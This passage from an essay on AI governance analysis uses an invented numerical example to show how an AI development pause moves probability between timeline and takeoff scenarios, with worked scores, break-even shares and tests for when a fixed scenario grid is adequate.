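| Cell | Probability without a pause | Value without a pause | Value with a pause |
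|---|---|---|---|
| Short/fast | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Short/slow | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Long/fast | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Long/slow | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Doing nothing scores 0.5125. The pause adds 0.05 in every cell, so on a fixed grid it scores 0.5625. But suppose it also moves worlds between cells as follows:

| Cell without a pause | Ends in short/fast | Ends in short/slow | Ends in long/fast | Ends in long/slow |
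|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short/fast | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Short/slow | 0% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Long/fast | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Long/slow | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The pause delays AI past the five-year mark in 40% of short/fast worlds and 60% of short/slow ones. It fails more often in the short/fast worlds because AI may arrive before governments act. When it delays AI in those worlds, takeoff is still fast because the pause doesn't make software research harder. In two thirds of the short/slow worlds where it delays AI, chips build up during the pause and make takeoff fast. The long-timeline worlds stay in the same categories because developers use up any stock of chips well before advanced AI arrives.

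So 0.14 of probability moves from short/fast to long/fast, 0.10 from short/slow to long/fast, and 0.05 from short/slow to long/slow. The pause now scores 0.5835. This is better than on the fixed grid, even though long/fast is now more than three times as likely, because most of the new long/fast worlds would otherwise have been short/fast, a worse scenario. The two shifts from short/slow offset each other, with a loss of 0.01 from one and a gain of 0.01 from the other.

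A more pessimistic analyst might expect the pause to last longer or end closer to the arrival of advanced AI, so that developers still have a large stock of chips in some long/slow worlds. If 30% of those worlds become long/fast, another 0.09 of probability moves from a cell worth 0.80 to one worth 0.50. The score falls by 0.027 to 0.5565, slightly below the fixed-grid score but still above the score for doing nothing.

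| Assumption | Short/fast | Short/slow | Long/fast | Long/slow | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.5125 |
| Pause, fixed grid | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.5625 |
| Pause, overhang only in short/slow worlds | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.5835 |
| Pause, overhang in long/slow worlds too | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.5565 |

### Scoring how a world reaches its cell

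These scores give the pause the same value in every long/fast world, regardless of how that world came about. But one pause might leave experienced inspectors and several years of extra alignment research, while another might collapse into a race between countries with large stockpiles of chips.

In the pessimistic version, the pause moves 0.33 of probability into long/fast. Suppose that an agreement collapses in half of those worlds, and that a collapse lowers a world's value from 0.50 to 0.40. The pause then scores 0.54. It would be worse than doing nothing only if the average value of all the worlds it moved into long/fast fell below about 0.37.

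A scenario can also change a lot without moving to another cell. In the table of takeoff lengths, the slowest takeoff shrinks from 36 months to 26 but still counts as "slow". The analyst should therefore record how long AI spends at each level of capability, who is ahead at each stage, and how the policy ends.

A policy may also include rules for changing course if an agreed warning sign appears. Robust decision making often uses such rules. For example, governments could lift a pause in stages if the stock of unused chips has grown beyond some level. A pause with this rule needs its own transition table, because developers would have less spare compute to use all at once.

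### How wrong can the table be?

Analysts will disagree about how many long/slow worlds become fast. They can avoid having to settle on one figure by finding the share at which the pause stops being worthwhile:

> break-even share = (0.5835 − 0.5125) ÷ (0.30 × 0.30) = 79%

The numerator is the pause's advantage over doing nothing if no long/slow worlds become fast. The denominator is the starting probability of long/slow multiplied by the value lost when takeoff becomes fast. Anyone who accepts the rest of the example and thinks that fewer than 79% of long/slow worlds would become fast should prefer the pause to doing nothing.

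But governments usually have other options. Suppose that a programme to train inspectors adds 0.06 in every cell and barely shifts worlds between cells, so it scores 0.5725. On a fixed grid, it beats the pause by 0.01. If the pause causes overhang only in short/slow worlds, the pause wins by 0.011. If 30% of the long/slow worlds also become fast, the programme wins by 0.016. The two options now tie when only 12% of long/slow worlds become fast, so the choice depends on a share that nobody can estimate well at present.

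### Testing policies together

Some policies do little alone but matter a lot when combined with others. One example is Gan's replay rule, which limits a laboratory's research compute after a pause. Without a pause, the rule has no effect, so in the invented case it scores 0.5125, the same as doing nothing.

Suppose governments add this rule to the pessimistic version of the pause, and developers comply throughout takeoff. Slow takeoffs then stay slow. The probabilities become 0.21, 0.10, 0.24 and 0.45, in the same order as before, and the score rises from 0.5565 to 0.6135. A screen that tested each policy separately would reject the rule as useless.

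Testing every combination of policies soon becomes impractical, since ten policies make 1,023 combinations. Testing a few packages that governments might adopt is more sensible. Some policies also make no sense in some scenarios. Kriegler and colleagues point out that a world split into rival blocs can hardly have a global carbon market. Such a world probably couldn't have a global AI pause either.

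### Objections to transition tables

The transition probabilities are guesses, which is the most obvious objection to using them. A grid with four cells needs 12 independent numbers for each policy, and nobody has good evidence for most of them. But a fixed grid also implies transition probabilities, 100% for staying in each cell and zero for every movement, and these are a poor guess for a policy meant to delay AI. Analysts can limit the guesswork by including only movements for which they can describe a mechanism and leaving the rest at zero, as in the pessimistic example, which has four movements.

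A more serious worry is that analysts will choose the numbers to suit their conclusions. In the example, a supporter of the pause could say that none of the long/slow worlds become fast, and an opponent could say that 30% do. Each would then find that their preferred option beat the alternative. Several precautions would make this harder:

- Different people could estimate the movements and the values, without seeing each other's figures.
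- The analyst could say what evidence would change each number.
- Supporters and opponents could each fill in a table, and the analyst could publish both with the break-even share.
- The same mechanism should apply to every policy. If unused chips make takeoff faster after a pause, they should also do so when an agreement that holds back algorithms but not chips collapses.

None of this would stop a determined analyst from manipulating the result, but readers could at least see which assumption produced it. An analyst can also manipulate a fixed grid through the choice of cells and values.

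Deeper parameters are harder to explain than timelines. A minister can understand "AI within five years" more easily than "high returns to software research". Forecasters have also made many more predictions about arrival dates than about research returns. The analyst can use the deeper parameters in the calculation and report the results as arrival dates and takeoff lengths. If a parameter is so uncertain that using it adds nothing, a rough transition table based on outcomes may be better.

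Finally, how much an axis's movement matters depends on its size relative to the rest of the policy's effect. Many interventions are too small to move an axis noticeably, but their benefits are tiny too. The earlier donation, for example, raises the chance of a pause by a tenth of a percentage point. If overhang occurs only in short/slow worlds, the donation is worth 0.001 × 0.071. A fixed grid gives 0.001 × 0.05, which is about 30% too low, the same proportional error as for the whole pause.

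### When is a fixed grid good enough?

A full transition table is a lot of work, and it isn't always necessary. A fixed grid can't change the verdict on a policy, compared with doing nothing, if:

> probability moved × (highest cell value − lowest cell value) < size of the policy's fixed-grid gain or loss

The left side is the largest error the movement could cause, because no world can gain or lose more than the difference between the best and worst cells under that policy. The analyst needs only an upper limit on the probability moved, which is easier to defend than a full table.

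In the invented case, the best and worst cells differ by 0.45. The pause gains 0.05 on the fixed grid, so that result is reliable only if the pause moves less than about 11% of the probability.

| Policy | Gain on the fixed grid | Probability moved | Largest possible error | Is a fixed grid enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training inspectors | 0.06 | At most 0.01 | 0.0045 | Yes |
| Pause | 0.05 | 0.29 to 0.38 | 0.13 to 0.17 | No |
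| Donation that makes the pause 0.1 points more likely | 0.00005 | 0.00029 to 0.00038 | 0.00013 to 0.00017 | No |

To compare two active policies, the analyst adds their largest possible errors and checks that the total is less than the difference between their fixed-grid scores. The inspectors score only 0.01 higher than the pause, so even a small movement could reverse their order. If the policies fail the test, the analyst has to look at where the probability goes, though the fixed-grid ranking may still be right.

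Economists have a related test for deciding when they can ignore Lucas's criticism. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) compares a policy's direct effect with how much such effects have varied in the past. If the effect is well within two standard deviations, people have little reason to think that the central bank has changed its approach, so the old model should still be reasonably accurate. Many changes that the US Federal Reserve routinely considers pass this test. *Estimating the effects of forward guidance in rational expectations models* (Harrison, 2014) recommends the same standard for simulations of central bank guidance about future policy.

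AI analysts don't have enough data to calculate such a statistic, but they can ask whether developers would see a delay as unusual. Release dates often move by weeks or months, so a fixed grid is probably good enough for a single six-week delay at one company. Leeper and Zha also find that a small, persistent change is more likely to make a model unreliable than a large, brief one. A rule that imposed a six-week delay before every major training run could therefore need a transition table, because developers would learn to expect the delay and plan their chip orders and research around it.
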